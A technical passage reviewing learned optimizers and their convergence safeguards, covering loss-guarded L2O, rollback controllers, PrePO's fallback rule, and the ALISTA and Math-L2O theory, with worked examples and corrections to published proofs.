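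Since μ ≤ L and a(2 − a) is at most 1, the factor in brackets is at least 0 and below 1, so the excess loss converges linearly to zero. By strong convexity, E(x) is at least (μ/2)‖x − x*‖², so the weights also converge to the minimizer.

The appendix of Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues gives a different factor, 1 − (a/(2μL))(1 − a/2), with μ in the denominator. It states the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality correctly but makes a slip in applying it. Doubling the loss function doubles both μ and L. With λ = a/L, gradient descent then visits the same points as before, so the rate should stay the same, but the printed factor changes.

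The printed rate can also be far too optimistic. For the loss ½(v² + 0.01u²), L = 1 and μ = 0.01. With a = 0.01, the printed factor is about 0.50, so the excess loss should roughly halve at every step. If v starts at zero and the learned proposals don't help, each step actually multiplies the loss by 0.9998, in line with the corrected factor. The theorem's conclusion still holds with the corrected factor, and under fewer conditions. The theorem requires λ to be below both 2μ and 2/L, but only the second limit is necessary.

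When a = 1, the factor is 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the condition number. On the bowl, this guarantees an error below 0.01 after 133 steps, whatever the learned rule proposes. The comparable guarantee for gradient descent alone was 132 steps.

The guarded method can still be slower than its fallback on a particular problem. On the bowl, starting from (0, 1), the fallback with step size 0.05 halves v at each step and brings it below 0.01 in 7 steps. If the learned rule first proposes (1.5, 0), the guard accepts it because its loss is 1.125 and the fallback's is 1.25. The remaining error is then along u, where the fallback shrinks it by only 5% per step. If the learned rule offers nothing better from then on, the run takes 99 steps to bring the error below 0.01. The guard compares losses only one step ahead, so it can accept a position that is harder to improve.

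The convergence theorem for Loss-Guarded L2O covers only gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, although Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues describe the guard as preserving the guarantee of any provably convergent optimizer. The proof requires the fallback optimizer to lower the loss by a definite amount from any starting point. Momentum methods don't meet this requirement because they can raise the loss for a few steps. Their convergence proofs also track a quantity that includes the previous step, and a jump by the learned optimizer would disrupt that quantity.

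### Non-convex losses

A footnote to the theorem states that in the non-convex case the method converges to a local minimum instead of the global one. The descent argument doesn't prove this. Without convexity, the first bound still holds, and adding it up over N steps with a = 1 gives

‖∇F(x₀)‖² + … + ‖∇F(x_{N−1})‖² ≤ 2L (F(x₀) − F_inf)

where F_inf is a lower bound on the loss. The gradient must therefore tend to zero, with the same guaranteed rate as for gradient descent on smooth functions. This allows the method to end at a saddle point, and it doesn't even force the weights to settle, since they could drift along a valley that flattens out for ever.

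The guard can also lead a run into a saddle point that its fallback would have avoided. The function ½u² + ¼v⁴ − ½v² has two minima, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a saddle at (0, 0). From (1, 0.1), gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 moves to (0.5, 0.15) and eventually reaches the minimum at (0, 1). If the learned optimizer proposes (0, 0) at the first step, the guard accepts it because the loss there is 0, compared with 0.114 at the fallback's point. The gradient at the saddle is zero, so the fallback never leaves it. Only gradient noise or a learned proposal with a lower loss could move the run away.

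Part of the theorem extends to non-convex functions. The proof of the linear rate uses strong convexity only through the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, so the loss converges to its lowest value at the same rate for any smooth function that satisfies this inequality. Such a function has no saddles or poor local minima, because its gradient is zero only where the loss is lowest.

### Ten steps, then ten fresh batches

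The loss of a neural network is an average over a large training set, so evaluating it twice per step would take a lot of computation. Training normally estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data, and gradient descent with this estimate is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Loss-Guarded L2O also compares losses on mini-batches. Starting from the current weights, the learned optimizer and SGD each take 10 steps on the same 10 mini-batches. The program then averages the loss of each resulting set of weights over 10 new mini-batches from the training data and keeps the set with the lower average. In the experiments a mini-batch has 128 examples, so each comparison uses 1,280.

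Taking 10 steps before comparing also lets the learned optimizer raise the loss temporarily. Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues observed that the optimizer usually begins by probing the loss surface, which raises the loss considerably before it falls, and they found that the optimizer needs this phase to work. A guard that compared every step would have stopped the probing. Heaton and colleagues used a trailing reference value in Safe-L2O for the same reason.

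Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues present their guard as needing less computation than Safe-L2O, which is true of the basic version. It uses one gradient at xₖ for both proposals and compares them with two loss evaluations, which need no backward pass through the network. Safe-L2O needs a second gradient, at the proposed point. With mini-batches this advantage disappears, because after the first step the two candidates have different weights and need separate gradients. Ten steps then require 19 gradients and 20 loss evaluations, while Safe-L2O needs about 20 gradients. Two processors can still compute the candidates at the same time, whereas Safe-L2O has to wait for the proposal before it can compute the gradient there. The loss guard also has only two settings to choose, the number of steps and the number of test batches.

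The theorem has a stochastic version, which assumes that the mini-batch gradients are correct on average and have bounded variance σ². After the same correction to μ, the expected excess loss satisfies

E(xₖ₊₁) ≤ [1 − (μ/L) a(2 − a)] E(xₖ) + a²σ²/(2L)

The last term keeps training with a fixed learning rate a from reaching the minimum. If a shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the expected excess loss also falls in proportion to 1/k.

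The experiments depart from this theorem in two ways. The proof assumes that the guard compares true losses, but in the experiments it compares estimates. The learning rate also falls with the 1.5 power of the step count, which is faster than the theorem allows. Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues justify this choice by stating that any power between 0 and 2 works. For any power above 1, the learning rates add up to a finite total, so the fallback, SGD, may stop short of the minimum. With the settings for the largest network, an initial rate of 0.01 and a time scale of 50,000 steps, the learning rates add up to about 1,000. Along a direction with a curvature of 0.001, SGD would then keep about 37% of its initial error however long it ran.

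### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The learned optimizer in the main experiments is an LSTM of the same size as the one Andrychowicz and colleagues used. Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues meta-trained it for roughly 10,000 outer steps, on runs of 100 steps each, to train a small network with one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then tested it on much longer runs with other data and other networks, using five random seeds per experiment. The other data included Circles and Spirals, two toy problems in which the network has to separate points in the plane; CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes; and 50 of the 200 classes of TinyImagenet. The convolutional networks in these tests, a type designed for images, differed in structure from the meta-training network.

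| Data | Network | Learned optimizer alone | With Safe-L2O's guard | With the loss guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (familiar) | familiar | fastest at first, diverges after about 1,000 steps | no divergence, but much of the early lead is gone | fast start, then steady progress |
| Circles (unfamiliar) | familiar | fast start, diverges later | no divergence, slower start | fast start, unstable after 20,000 steps |
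| Spirals (unfamiliar) | familiar | gets past a poor solution where SGD stays stuck | also gets past it, more slowly | as fast, and ahead of both components after 50,000 steps |
| MNIST (familiar) | convolutional, 3 layers | diverges very quickly | diverges | follows SGD |
| CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar) | convolutional | diverges very quickly | diverges very quickly | uses SGD from the start |
| TinyImagenet, 50 classes (unfamiliar) | convolutional, 5 layers | diverges to high loss | loss overflows at once | almost identical to SGD |

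In the first row, the learned optimizer beat every other method early on but lost ground at about ten times the length of its meta-training runs, so a learned optimizer may need a guard even on the task it was trained for. Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues describe this as the common pattern, in which learned optimizers lead at first and then plateau while a classical method catches up. They report that unguarded learned optimizers at the time worked for only about 1,000 steps on neural networks, while guarded ones ran successfully for up to millions.

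The step at which divergence begins depends on how the optimizer was meta-trained. A second LSTM, meta-trained on 600-step runs of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained the small MNIST network for about 100,000 steps before it began to diverge. Both optimizers are small LSTMs from 2022, while later designs such as VeLO and the optimizer in *Celo2* (2026) build on a small feed-forward network.

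The guarded method beat both of its components on Spirals for the reason shown in the bowl example. Each component makes progress that the other cannot, and alternating between them combines the two. On the convolutional networks, the guard prevents a severe failure but adds no speed. The result is roughly what SGD would have achieved, with more than twice the computation.

Safe-L2O's convergence guarantee does not extend to convolutional networks, so its failures on them do not contradict its theorem. Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues remark that the method performs very badly in practice despite being guaranteed to converge in the long run. They searched for better settings on the MNIST convolutional network without success, but note that further tuning might help.

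The loss guard also depends on a stable fallback optimizer. In early runs with convolutional networks, Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues set SGD's learning rate too high, and the guarded method diverged as soon as it switched to SGD. The guard picks the candidate with the lower loss even if both candidates increase the loss. They cut the rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 for two of the experiments with the second learned optimizer, which probably explains part of SGD's poor performance as a baseline there.

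Adam, the standard adaptive optimizer, often beat the guarded method in the long run when the fallback was plain SGD. Using Adam as the fallback gave considerably better results on Spirals, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Noise in the comparison

The instability on Circles comes from the guard. Late in a run the loss is low and the two candidates are nearly equally good, so the difference between their losses can be smaller than the random error of a loss averaged over 10 mini-batches. The guard then accepts harmful steps too often.

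Suppose the learned candidate is truly worse, by a tenth of the standard deviation of the loss difference across mini-batches. If that difference is roughly normally distributed, the learned candidate will still have the lower average loss about 38% of the time over 10 mini-batches, and about 4 times in a million over 2,000.

By the corrected proof with a = 1, if the guard sometimes keeps a point whose loss exceeds the fallback's by up to ε, each step satisfies E(xₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − 1/κ)E(xₖ) + ε. The contraction outweighs the error while the excess loss E is large, but in the long run E is guaranteed only to fall below about κε. A guard with a fixed number of test batches therefore works well early and stops helping near the minimum, especially on badly conditioned problems.

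Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues suspected this cause when they published, and later tested it in an added appendix. When they raised both settings from 10 to 2,000 on Circles, the instability disappeared. Using 5,000 steps and 2,000 test batches also worked in two experiments with the second learned optimizer. They did not rerun the most serious case, a convolutional network on MNIST with the second learned optimizer, where the loss guard diverged significantly after 100,000 steps while Safe-L2O's guard kept the learned optimizer under control. The program was switching rapidly between the two optimizers at that point, which suggests that noise was again the cause.

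Raising the number of steps between comparisons and the number of test batches together keeps the computation per step constant, but it can waste progress early in the run. If the learned optimizer leads at step 1,000 but has fallen behind by step 2,000, a guard that compares only every 2,000 steps discards all 2,000 of its steps and loses the early lead. Prémont-Schwarz and colleagues suggest starting with small values and increasing them when the two losses become hard to distinguish, but they did not test this.

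### Undoing a bad step

Two papers from 2026 apply related tests to neural-network training without a learned optimizer. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, describes a controller that can undo any step of an ordinary optimizer. After each proposed step, the controller measures the loss on a fixed set of 16 validation examples and compares it with a moving average of the losses measured at earlier accepted steps. If the new loss exceeds this average by no more than a tolerance ε, the controller accepts the step. Otherwise, it restores the last accepted weights and the optimizer's memory, which could carry the effect of the bad step forward if left unchanged.

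The check adds little overhead because it needs only a forward pass on 16 examples and a stored copy of the last good state, but its guarantee is correspondingly limited. An accepted step provably never has a measured loss more than ε above the reference, but the reference can rise. Over many steps, the proven ceiling on the measured loss is its starting value plus ε for each step taken.

That bound is looser than necessary. If the moving average gives weight w to the newest measurement, an accepted step can raise the reference by at most wε, so after t further steps the measured loss is at most (1 + wt)ε above its starting value. With w = 0.1, the allowed rise after 250 steps is about 26ε, against 250ε from Or's bound. Both bounds grow without limit as t increases. The loss guard could tolerate an error of ε because the fallback's progress kept shrinking the excess loss, but the controller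 has no fallback step. When it rejects a step, the parameters stay unchanged, so a run with every step rejected would also satisfy the theorem. Or presents the result as a safety property and does not claim convergence.

Or trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a small character-level language model for 250 steps each, with 20 random seeds, and multiplied the gradients by 300 for 10 steps starting at step 120. Without the controller, the validation loss rose sharply and recovered slowly. With it, the loss peaked lower and recovered faster, and the controller rarely intervened outside the steps with enlarged gradients. When the training loss triggered rollbacks instead, detection was delayed and there were many false alarms. Or does not compare the controller with gradient clipping, a standard precaution that limits the length of each gradient and would have reduced the effect of the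 enlarged gradients. Or also does not test whether the controller helps with failures that arise naturally in long runs.

Rolling back does not change the update rule, whereas the optimizer in *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) rewrites its own update code during the run and can do so in response to a loss spike.

### Whether to switch back after a failure

Safe-L2O and the loss guard both let the faster method return as soon as it passes the test again. Swapnil, Saha and colleagues tested this choice directly in *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026). Their method, PrePO, speeds up a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model answers problems and receives a reward for each answer that a program can verify. Generating the answers is slow, so it helps to move the model's parameters as far as possible on each batch.

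PrePO first takes two trial steps on the batch and records how each weight's movement changes from the first to the second. If a weight moved by 1 and then by 0.9, PrePO assumes that each later movement will be 0.9 times the previous one, and predicts a total movement of 4.1 after five steps. If a weight moved by 1 and then back by 0.5, it predicts a total of 0.69. PrePO then discards the trial steps, returns to the starting point, moves a set fraction of the way to the predicted endpoint, and takes one real optimizer step from there. This requires three backward passes, however far ahead it predicts.

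PrePO makes its prediction with a fixed formula and no meta-training, so it is not a learned optimizer. Like one, however, it takes bold steps that work under some conditions and fail under others. Its safeguard monitors the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. If the entropy changes sharply, PrePO turns the prediction off and continues with ordinary optimizer steps.

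Swapnil and colleagues compared three versions of this rule on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters over 300 training steps. One version never turned the prediction off, one suspended it for one step at each alarm, and one turned it off permanently at the first alarm. These are the percentages of problems solved after training.

| Benchmark (number of problems) | No fallback | Temporary fallback | Permanent fallback |
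|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 70.60 | 77.20 | 75.40 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 3.33 | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 10.00 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| AMC 2023 (83) | 42.17 | 56.63 | 55.42 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 22.79 | 26.10 | 29.41 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 37.54 | 39.61 | 43.03 |
| Mean of the six | 31.07 | 37.70 | 38.88 |

Either kind of fallback is clearly better than none. Permanent fallback has the best mean, but temporary fallback scores higher on MATH-500 and AMC 2023. The mean also gives the 30 problems of each AIME contest as much weight as the 674 of OlympiadBench. Over all 1,589 problems, the three versions solved 707, 779 and 802. The gap of 23 problems between temporary and permanent fallback is small, and another run could reverse it, since the comparison reports only one score for each version.

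In the temporary version, the alarm went off more than 130 times in 300 steps, because the prediction kept restarting, overshooting and triggering it again. Swapnil and colleagues argue that this disturbed the running averages that the ordinary optimizer keeps. A guard on a learned optimizer could cause the same problem if its fallback also kept running averages, as Adam does. The permanent version used the prediction for roughly the first 85 steps, when the prediction was most accurate, and then needed only a third as many backward passes per step.

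Permanent fallback is also easier to analyse. Once the prediction is off for good, the remaining steps are those of the ordinary optimizer, so any guarantee it has from an arbitrary starting point applies. Safe-L2O's proof handles the case of finitely many accepted proposals in the same way. The convergence theorems for PrePO assume that the prediction stays on or off throughout, and they guarantee only that the method reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point. For the version with adaptive steps, Swapnil and colleagues extend the result to a single switch, with a larger constant in the bound, but not to a run that switches back and forth 130 times.

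## ALISTA and Math-L2O: fixing the form of the update and learning the rest

A safeguard leaves the learned rule unrestricted and tests each update it proposes. A designer can instead restrict the rule before training by deriving which parts of the update formula a convergent method must have, then training only the rest. This approach began with sparse recovery, where the classical method is simple enough for designers to identify which parts matter.

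### From ISTA to a trained network

For the LASSO function ½‖Ax − d‖² + τ‖x‖₁, ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = η_θ(xₖ + (1/L) Aᵀ(d − Axₖ)), with θ = τ/L

where L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. The function η_θ, called soft-thresholding, shrinks every entry by θ and stops at zero, so with θ = 0.5 the vector (2, −0.3) becomes (1.5, 0).

*Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off in choosing the weight τ. The LASSO solution differs from the true signal x* by an amount of order τ, so an accurate answer needs a small τ. With a small τ, however, ISTA converges only at a 1/k rate until the set of nonzero entries stops changing. With a large τ, it converges linearly, but to a less accurate answer.

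Gregor and LeCun introduced learned ISTA, or LISTA, in 2010. They rewrote the ISTA step as

xₖ₊₁ = η_θ(W₁d + W₂xₖ), with W₁ = Aᵀ/L and W₂ = I − AᵀA/L

and treated a fixed number of steps as the layers of a neural network. Each layer has its own W₁, W₂ and θ, all trainable, and training minimizes the average squared distance between the last layer's output and the true signal. (Gregor and LeCun worked on sparse coding, where no true signal exists. As *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) notes, they used a classical solver's estimate as the target.) On signals like those in training, a network of 10 to 20 layers matches ISTA's accuracy in 10 to 100 times fewer steps.

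The theory of these networks concerns convergence to the true signal x*, whereas ISTA and the Safe-L2O guard are designed to reach the LASSO's minimizer, which differs slightly from x*.

### How the two matrices must fit together

Chen and colleagues asked what the weights must look like if the layer outputs are to converge to x*. They assume noise-free measurements, d = Ax*, and signals with at most s nonzero entries, none larger than B in size. If the outputs converge uniformly over all such signals, and the matrices W₂ stay bounded, then as the layer number grows

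W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0 and θ → 0.

The proof compares a signal with its double. Once the output is close to x*, one more layer must leave it almost unchanged. On the nonzero entries, soft-thresholding subtracts θ times the sign of each entry, so

(I − W₂ − W₁A) x* ≈ θ · sign(x*).

Replacing x* with 2x* doubles the left side and leaves the right side as it was. Both sides must therefore be close to zero.

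The first limit makes one of the two matrices redundant. Setting W₂ = I − W₁A in every layer and writing W for the transpose of W₁ gives

xₖ₊₁ = η_θ(xₖ + Wᵀ(d − Axₖ)).

This is ISTA with a trainable matrix in place of A/L. The measurements now enter the network only through the mismatch d − Axₖ, which is zero at the true signal x*. The step therefore changes x* only through the thresholding, which weakens with depth.

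Chen and colleagues checked the theorem on a 16-layer LISTA network without built-in coupling. After training, both the thresholds and the difference between W₂ and I − W₁A shrank towards zero in the later layers. A network with the coupling built in had the same final accuracy and better intermediate outputs, with about a third of the parameters.

They also proved a positive result. If s is small enough, there *exist* weights and thresholds for which

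‖xₖ − x*‖ ≤ sB e^(−ck) + Cσ

for every signal in the class, where σ bounds the measurement noise and c and C are positive constants that depend only on A and s. Without noise this is linear convergence from the first layer, which ISTA generally lacks. The theorem does not imply that training will find these weights.

### ALISTA: computing the matrix in advance

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, showed that the matrix W does not need training. Without noise, the correction Wᵀ(d − Axₖ) equals WᵀA(x* − xₖ), so if WᵀA were the identity, one step would reach x*. This is impossible when A has fewer rows than columns, but W can be chosen to bring WᵀA close to the identity. Column i of W should have an inner product of 1 with column i of A, and its inner products with the other columns of A, called crosstalk, should be as close to 0 as possible. The smallest achievable value of the largest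 crosstalk is the generalized mutual coherence of A, written ν below.

Liu and colleagues compute W before training by minimizing the sum of the squares of all entries of WᵀA, subject to the condition that each detector responds with exactly 1 to its own column. This is a convex quadratic problem that involves A and no training signals. Training then sets two numbers per layer, a step size γ and a threshold θ:

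xₖ₊₁ = η_θ(xₖ + γ Wᵀ(d − Axₖ)).

For a matrix with 250 rows and 500 columns and a network of 16 layers, the number of trained parameters falls as follows.

| Network | What training sets | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA | two matrices and a threshold per layer | 6,000,016 |
| LISTA with coupling | one matrix and a threshold per layer | 2,000,016 |
| TiLISTA | one shared matrix, a step size and a threshold per layer | 125,032 |
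| ALISTA | a step size and a threshold per layer | 32 |

At this problem size, ALISTA trained in 6 minutes, while the coupled network took about an hour and a half on the same hardware. ALISTA reached comparable accuracy, and without noise it ended with the lowest error of the four types.

To illustrate the steps, consider a 2×3 matrix whose columns are unit vectors at 120° to one another, the first being (1, 0). The best detectors are the columns themselves, and ν = 0.5. Let γ = 1 and x* = (1, 0, 0), with the iteration starting at zero. For single-entry signals of size at most 1, the theory prescribes thresholds of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

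| Layer | Before thresholding | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −0.25, −0.25) | 0.25 | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −0.125, −0.125) | 0.125 | (0.875, 0, 0) |

The detectors detect the true entry immediately but also produce false entries. The threshold is just large enough to remove the false entries, but it also reduces the true entry by the same amount, so the error halves at each layer instead of vanishing.

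### The linear rate and its conditions

The general theorem in the ALISTA paper makes this argument precise. It assumes noise-free measurements, signals bounded by B, and

s < (1 + 1/ν)/2.

The threshold at each layer must equal γν times the largest total error, summed over entries, that any signal in the class could still have. No false entry then ever appears. The crosstalk adds at most γν times the total error to any entry that should be zero, and the threshold removes that much. On each true entry, the error comes from the crosstalk of the other true entries and from the threshold. Adding these up over s entries multiplies the total error by at most

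q = γ(2s − 1)ν + |1 − γ|

per layer. The condition on s makes q less than 1 for γ = 1 and for a range of values around it, so the error is at most sB times qᵏ after k layers. With ν = 0.1 and γ = 1, the factor is 0.5 for signals with 3 nonzero entries and 0.9 for 5, and there is no guarantee for 6.

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For randomly drawn signals, with high probability, no choice of matrices and thresholds within a broad class that avoids false entries gives faster than linear convergence. Training the matrices freely within this class might improve the constant, but convergence would still be at best linear.

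The sparsity condition is strict. In the experiments, A has 250 rows and 500 columns, so WᵀA has 500 ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most 250. Some of its other entries must then be at least 1/√499, about 0.045, in absolute value, however W is chosen. The condition therefore allows at most 11 nonzero entries, but the test signals have about 50, so the theorem does not explain why ALISTA works well on them.

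A second gap between theorem and practice is that the theorem sets the thresholds from the worst remaining error over the whole class, whereas ALISTA learns them from examples. Liu and colleagues plotted the learned values and found them consistent with the theory, since the step sizes stayed bounded and the ratio θ/γ followed the largest error on the test set.

Since the thresholds are chosen for signals of a given size, ALISTA can fail on larger ones. In the example above, suppose x* is (2, 0, 0), with the same thresholds. The first layer gives (1.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the later, smaller thresholds never remove the two false entries. The outputs settle at (5/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is the wrong signal even though it reproduces the measurements exactly. ALISTA without its guard diverged in the Safe-L2O experiments, where the unfamiliar signals were both larger and less sparse.

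The matrix W is also specific to one A. Liu and colleagues perturbed every entry of A with random noise of standard deviation up to about 0.02 or 0.03, against a typical entry size of 0.06. Although ALISTA's training had included perturbed matrices, it then did worse than FISTA, a version of ISTA with momentum that needs no training. A variant in which a small network computes W from the perturbed matrix beat FISTA throughout the range of perturbations used in training.

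Several later papers change how ALISTA's step sizes and thresholds are chosen. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) uses an LSTM to compute them for each signal, because values that suit the average signal can be poor for an individual one. Its advantage over existing methods grows as the number of measurements falls. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) instead adds momentum and reduces training to tuning hyperparameters. *Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead* (2022) extends the theory to signals whose nonzero entries come in blocks. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019), which keeps A itself as the matrix and learns only step sizes, reports that ALISTA fails in its setup.

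### Math-L2O: two conditions on any smooth rule

ALISTA's theory covers only one problem and one classical method. In *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask what form any learned update rule must have if it works on smooth convex functions. Their model is now called Math-L2O.

They start from a rule with no built-in structure,

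xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − Uₖ(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ))

where Uₖ can be any differentiable function whose derivatives stay below a fixed bound. They then impose two conditions.

1. A solution stays put in the limit: Uₖ(x*, 0) → 0 as k grows, for every minimizer x*.
2. All runs converge: from any starting point, the iterates tend to some minimizer of f.

Under these conditions, every step of the run has the form

Uₖ(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ)) = Pₖ∇f(xₖ) + bₖ

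where the matrices Pₖ are bounded and the vectors bₖ tend to zero. Liu and colleagues name Pₖ the preconditioner and bₖ the bias. Gradient descent has Pₖ = hI and no bias. Newton's method uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives as Pₖ, and Nesterov's accelerated method fits the same form with its momentum term as the bias.

The proof takes a few lines. By the mean value theorem, there are bounded matrices J₁ and J₂ such that

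Uₖ(xₖ, ∇f(xₖ)) − Uₖ(x*, 0) = J₁(xₖ − x*) + J₂∇f(xₖ).

Let Pₖ = J₂ and bₖ = J₁(xₖ − x*) + Uₖ(x*, 0). The first term of bₖ vanishes in the limit because xₖ converges to x*, and the second because x* is a fixed point of the update in the limit.

### A necessary form is not a sufficient one

Under the theorem, the convergence conditions imply the form of the update, but Liu and colleagues state that a rule of this form need not satisfy either condition. For example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 has this form, with Pₖ = 0.25I and bₖ = 0, but it diverges on the bowl ½(u² + 10v²). A bias that shrinks to zero can also cause divergence. If Pₖ = 0 and every entry of bₖ is 1/k, the steps shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit, so the point never converges.

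The form also excludes very little. In any run that converges, the steps xₖ − xₖ₊₁ tend to zero, so one can set Pₖ = 0 and call the entire step the bias, and the theorem's conclusion holds without referring to the gradient. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a good rule has to make much use of its preconditioner. It is useful as a design suggestion, because a designer can control Pₖ and bₖ individually if a network outputs them separately.

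Liu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that constrain only where the optimizer's path ends. They argue that worst-case analysis constrains the whole path, which makes the methods derived from it much slower on the particular problems a user cares about. Their summary table lists "theory" as an advantage of their method over unstructured learned optimizers, but this theory consists of the necessary conditions and does not include a convergence guarantee. The correction scheme of Martin and Belgioioso, by contrast, converges for any values of the trained parameters.

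### Kinks and momentum

Many useful functions have kinks, such as the term τ‖x‖₁ in the LASSO. Liu and colleagues write the function as F = f + r, with f smooth and r convex but possibly kinked. The gradient doesn't exist at a kink, so a subgradient replaces it, which is the slope of any line that touches the function there and never rises above it.

For r(x) = |x|, the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its size doesn't shrink near the minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that if a rule uses the subgradient at the current point and converges uniformly from all starting points between −1 and 1, its step sizes must shrink to zero, which usually makes it slow.

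They therefore use the subgradient at the *new* point. The new point then appears on both sides of the equation, but for a symmetric positive definite Pₖ the equation has exactly one solution:

xₖ₊₁ = prox(xₖ − Pₖ∇f(xₖ) − bₖ)

Here prox(z) is the point that minimizes r(x) plus half the squared distance from x to z, with Pₖ⁻¹ weighting the distance. For the LASSO with a diagonal Pₖ, prox is soft-thresholding with a separate threshold for each entry, and the choice Pₖ = I/L with no bias gives back ISTA. (The theorem as printed has a minus sign in front of the subgradient, while its proof has the correct plus sign.)

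To include momentum, Liu and colleagues let the rule use a second point yₖ, computed from the last two iterates. The same argument shows that, if both sequences converge to the solution, the second point has the form

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + Aₖ(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + a vanishing bias

where the bounded matrix Aₖ, the accelerator, generalizes Nesterov's momentum coefficient.

### The trained model on unfamiliar problems

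Liu and colleagues first trained a network to output all of these components, then removed them one by one. Leaving out the biases improved the results. When the network did produce biases, they fell to small values within about ten steps but not to exactly zero, and the theory requires them to vanish. The final model, L2O-PA, learns only a diagonal preconditioner pₖ and a diagonal accelerator aₖ:

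xₖ₊₁ = prox(yₖ − pₖ∇f(yₖ))
yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + aₖ(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

The products are taken entry by entry. An LSTM like the one Andrychowicz and colleagues used computes pₖ and aₖ for each coordinate from that coordinate's value and gradient.

Removing the biases guarantees part of the first condition. If the current and previous points both equal a solution, the next point does too, for any positive pₖ and any aₖ. The second condition is not guaranteed, because multiplying a function by 100 requires a preconditioner 100 times smaller, and the formula does not force the LSTM to output one.

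Meta-training used 32,000 random problems and runs of 100 steps. For the LASSO, A was 250 × 500 and different in every problem, which is harder than ALISTA's setting of one fixed matrix. The second kind of problem was logistic regression, which fits a linear model to yes/no labels, with a penalty like the LASSO's. The "gap" below is the function value minus the minimum, divided by the minimum.

| Test problems | Difference from meta-training | L2O-PA | Comparison |
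|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO, random data | none | gap of 10⁻³ after 21 steps, 10⁻⁶ after 42 | Adam with a self-tuning learning rate takes 477 steps to 10⁻³ and never reaches 10⁻⁶ |
| LASSO, photograph patches | real data, 64 × 128 matrix | converges to machine precision | two earlier LSTM optimizers struggle to reach 10⁻² |
| Logistic regression, Ionosphere | real data, 34 features instead of 50 | converges within 100 steps | FISTA needs more than 10 times as many |
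| Logistic regression, Spambase | real data, 57 features | gap of 10⁻³ after 10 steps, 10⁻⁶ after 33 | almost 20 times faster than FISTA |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 features, 10,000 steps | relative error of 10⁻² after 300 steps | FISTA needs more than 2,500 |

L2O-PA also did better than the other learned methods on LASSO problems ten times larger in each dimension. A version trained only on the LASSO converged faster than FISTA on logistic regression. Each L2O-PA step takes roughly three times as long as a step of the self-tuning Adam, but L2O-PA needs so many fewer steps that it takes less time overall.

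These are large shifts in data and size, and the earlier LSTM optimizers handled them badly, which suggests that the structure itself helps a rule generalize. But the tests cover only convex functions with the same penalty term, and the curves show averages, which can hide an occasional failure. On CIFAR-10, L2O-PA stayed stable for 10,000 steps while the other learned optimizers fluctuated wildly, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles to converge quickly late in the run, which is a familiar weakness.

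### A proof that includes training

None of these theorems shows that training leads to a convergent rule. Song, Lin and Xu (2025), in *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove a result of this kind for a simplified Math-L2O model on least squares, f(x) = ½‖Ax − d‖². A has more columns than rows, and its rows are linearly independent, so some x fits the measurements exactly and the minimum is zero. The learned rule has no momentum:

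xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − (1/L) pₜ∇f(xₜ₋₁)

A network computes the step sizes pₜ, and a final sigmoid keeps each between 0 and 2. If the sigmoid's input is zero, every pₜ equals 1 and the rule is ordinary gradient descent with step size 1/L.

The standard bound for gradient descent after T steps is (L/T)‖x₀ − x*‖². Song and colleagues show that after k iterations of training, the learned rule's loss after T steps is at most

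rₖ · (L/T)‖x₀ − x*‖²

where rₖ shrinks geometrically as k grows. Training thus starts from gradient descent's guarantee and improves it by a fixed factor at a time. The proof requires one very wide layer, with a width proportional to the number of training problems times the number of unknowns. It also requires a specific, non-random initialization and matching learning rates for the training.

The bound describes only how well training fits the rule to the problems in the training set. It does not cover new problems, even ones from the same distribution. The 1/T baseline is also loose for this class. The rows of A are independent, so f satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and plain gradient descent already converges linearly.

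The sigmoid provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on training. When every entry of pₜ lies between 0 and 2, the descent condition for an L-smooth function holds whatever the network computes, so the loss never rises, even on problems unlike those in training. If the function is also strongly convex, the iterates stay in a bounded region, where a network with fixed weights keeps the entries of pₜ away from 0 and 2, and the iterates converge to the minimizer. The user has to know L, and convergence may be slow. L2O-PA doesn't limit its step sizes based on L, and its momentum could break the argument even if it did.

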